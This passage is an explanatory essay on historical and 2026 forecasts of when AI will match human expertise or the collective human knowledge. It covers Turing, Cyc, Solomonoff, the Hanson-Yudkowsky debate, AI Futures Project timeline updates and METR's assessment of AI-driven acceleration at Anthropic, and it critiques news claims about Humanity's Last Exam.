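Alan Turing made one of the first estimates of this kind in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He guessed that a machine would need to store about a billion binary digits to carry on a typed conversation, the same figure that Landauer later gave for what a person remembers. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the program in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

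The arithmetic is sound (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion), but Turing wanted a faster method. He suggested building a simple machine that could learn, then educating it like a child. Developers eventually did something closer to that. At Turing's pace, sixty programmers would need 91,000 years to type the two trillion bits that the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example can store.

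In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project that employed people to write common-sense facts and rules by hand in a logical language, for example that a person who has died stays dead. In 1986 he estimated that finishing it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, after well over a thousand person-years of work, and it still lacked the general common sense he had hoped for.

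Lenat's main error was underestimating the size of the stock, which was at least a hundred times larger than he thought. Each entry took much less effort than he expected, though the later entries may have been simpler than the rules he first had in mind. Estimates of the collective threshold could also be too low, since nobody has counted unwritten knowledge either.

### Solomonoff on matching a research community

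Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning, addressed a question closer to this one. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists milestones including a general theory of problem solving, a machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns in usable form, and a machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics. The last two milestones are a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community and one with many times that capacity.

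He expected about ten years to pass between the first human-level machine and ten thousand copies of it, enough to match the computer scientists of the day. After that he modelled a feedback loop. Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machines. Then

growth of c = R × x

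growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

The value 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years when c stays at 1. As machines join the community, x grows faster, so the same money buys more machines. If R is 0.1, each year's budget would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at starting prices, and c becomes infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, c becomes infinite after about 21 years.

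Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and settled for a community at least 100 times as large. He estimated that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand of them would cost a total of $100 million around 2025. Adding eleven years gives 2036. Because Solomonoff was unsure how long the general theory would take, the transcriber of the online edition derives a much wider range for the final milestone, from 2022 to 2076.

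That range hasn't ended, so Solomonoff could still be right about the date, but he was wrong about the order, because language models learned to read English text without anyone first finding a general theory of problem solving. His assumption that computing power is the only input was reasonable for computer science, where most tests run on computers. It would fail for cardiology, because his equations have no term for data, experiments or checks.

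In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed, because ten thousand scientists communicate slowly, in words, while the parts of one large machine would have direct access to each other's ideas. A single system with expertise in every field might have the same advantage, but neither case has been tested.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on gathering knowledge piece by piece

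In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how suddenly machines would overtake people. Hanson thought that a capable mind consists mostly of content, meaning many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which many groups would build up and trade over years. He admired Cyc for its emphasis on content. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into how minds work could let a single system improve itself from below human ability to far above it, perhaps in weeks or even hours, and that the system would acquire the content it needed on its own.

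The development of language models fits neither Hanson's account nor Yudkowsky's well. The models needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson would have predicted. One general method extracted that content from text people had written for other purposes, without anyone entering it piece by piece, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. The models then improved over years rather than weeks.

The question is still open for knowledge that isn't in text, and Davidson and Reed now disagree about much the same thing. If learning methods become efficient enough, a system could learn a rare skill from a few months of recordings. Otherwise, Hanson's slow accumulation fairly describes the middle and slow columns above.

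### What AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group publishes regular forecasts for three milestones:

- an "automated coder", which a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers;
- a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI;
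- a "top-expert-dominating AI", at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed substantially in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the automated coder for mid-2028 and Eli Lifland forecast it for mid-2030. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the figure to 75%.

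By August the group had a new method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the speed-up "uplift" and assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

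or the spring of 2028. The result depends on knowing the present uplift, and the available evidence ranged from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In April, Lifland had expected even an automated coder, an easier milestone, to arrive only in mid-2030.

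The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks with access to the company, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

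This figure should be treated with caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other analyses of the same scores, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion. The figure covers only well-specified tasks, which do not include deciding what is worth investigating.

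The Indian Express also reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, the pace of progress only doubled despite that gain. Amdahl's law suggests that this could be because most of the remaining time is spent on training runs and experiments that AI assistance doesn't shorten. The other possible explanation is that the employees overestimated how much the model helped them.

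Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI and dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
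| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods draw on information from one company, much of it the judgement of the company's own staff. An error there would shift several dates together. The February date is particularly unreliable because the surviving runs come from the extreme tail of the model. Even in its fastest version, the chance that AI would speed up progress so much by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

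Mowshowitz replied in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat under 50%. He agreed that shorter forecasts were justified but thought some people were overreacting, and he pointed out that forecasters are often predicting different milestones.

The group assumes for all its dates that no government or company deliberately slows development. In the August update, the AI Futures Project also named training data and unknown serial bottlenecks as two omissions from its model that matter for knowledge. The project assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, and Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen the forecast a little. Brendan Halstead allowed a 25% chance that the bottlenecks would make the step from an automated coder to a top-expert-dominating AI take at least six months.

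### Comparing the definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

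Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, has two well-known questions on the subject. The first concerns a "weakly general" system, which must pass a conversation test, a language-reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The second concerns a general system, which must withstand two hours of hostile questioning, answer exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car.

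| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | none; covers AI research only |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | specialist |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts surveyed in spring 2026 | better than the 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 | specialist, with a lower bar in each field |
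| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | August 2028 | none |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI | October 2032 | none |

The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, not from different definitions. The expert panel's milestone sets a lower standard in each occupation than the AI Futures one, yet its date is more than two decades later. The panel and Metaculus figures predate METR's assessment, and some of the forecasters may have changed their minds since.

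None of these milestones requires a system to know what experts haven't written down, or to produce more than the world's laboratories. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would cut the first input for the discovery threshold from four years to about one at most, but the middle total would stay at 9.6 years because the laboratories would still take 7.6. The total would fall only if the system helped to expand laboratory capacity, persuaded existing laboratories to run its experiments, or made most of its discoveries on computers.

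### The claim that AI would pass human knowledge within a year

In spring 2026 several news sites reported that AI might overtake human experts within twelve months. Asianet Newsable, citing the Daily Mail, wrote that AI may soon surpass "the collective knowledge of human experts". The Mail's story was narrower. Briefly's summary, which carries the Mail's headline, *AI is just one year away from beating 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, concerns a single test of 2,500 questions.

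*Artificial intelligence ready to score full marks* (Donaldson, 2026), published on 30 March, also cites the Mail and attributes the twelve-month prediction to researchers at Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam. None of the researchers it quotes by name gives that figure. Calvin Zhang, Scale's research lead, praises recent progress, and Kate Olszewska of Google DeepMind says only that developers could get there "pretty quickly" if they cared about nothing else. The prediction had changed from one about full marks on a single exam to one about everything that experts know.

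The exam can't support the larger claim. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of closed-ended questions, so somebody already knew each answer. Phan and colleagues caution, in a passage quoted by the University of Sydney (2026), that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions of this kind but would not be enough to show more general abilities. Even if the 2,500 questions had been a random sample with one question per scholarly work, a system with a perfect score could still be ignorant of about 340,000 works, and the score would not measure catheter skills or knowledge of abandoned drug projects.

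Asianet Newsable reports Zhang's view that creativity, judgement and hands-on expertise such as surgery will probably remain hard for AI. This view is difficult to reconcile with the article's opening sentence.

An earlier forecast similar to the narrower one proved too optimistic. In February 2025 OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6% on the exam, and McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, quoted Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest, who thought that AI could saturate it within twelve months. A year later Google's Gemini had reached 45.9%. At 19.3 points a year, the remaining 54.1 points would have taken another 2.8 years. This is only a rough check, because scores rarely rise in a straight line and the two systems may not have had the same tools. Tung Nguyen, who wrote 73 of the questions, told Texas A&M (2026) in February 2026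 that the gap between AI and human experts "remains wide".

The twelve months run until March 2027, so the prediction about the exam could still come close, although full marks are a strange target because a system that answers correctly would lose marks wherever the official answers are wrong. Passing the collective threshold, which means surpassing everything human experts know, would take a year and a half even with every input at its fast value and all the work started on the day the articles appeared.
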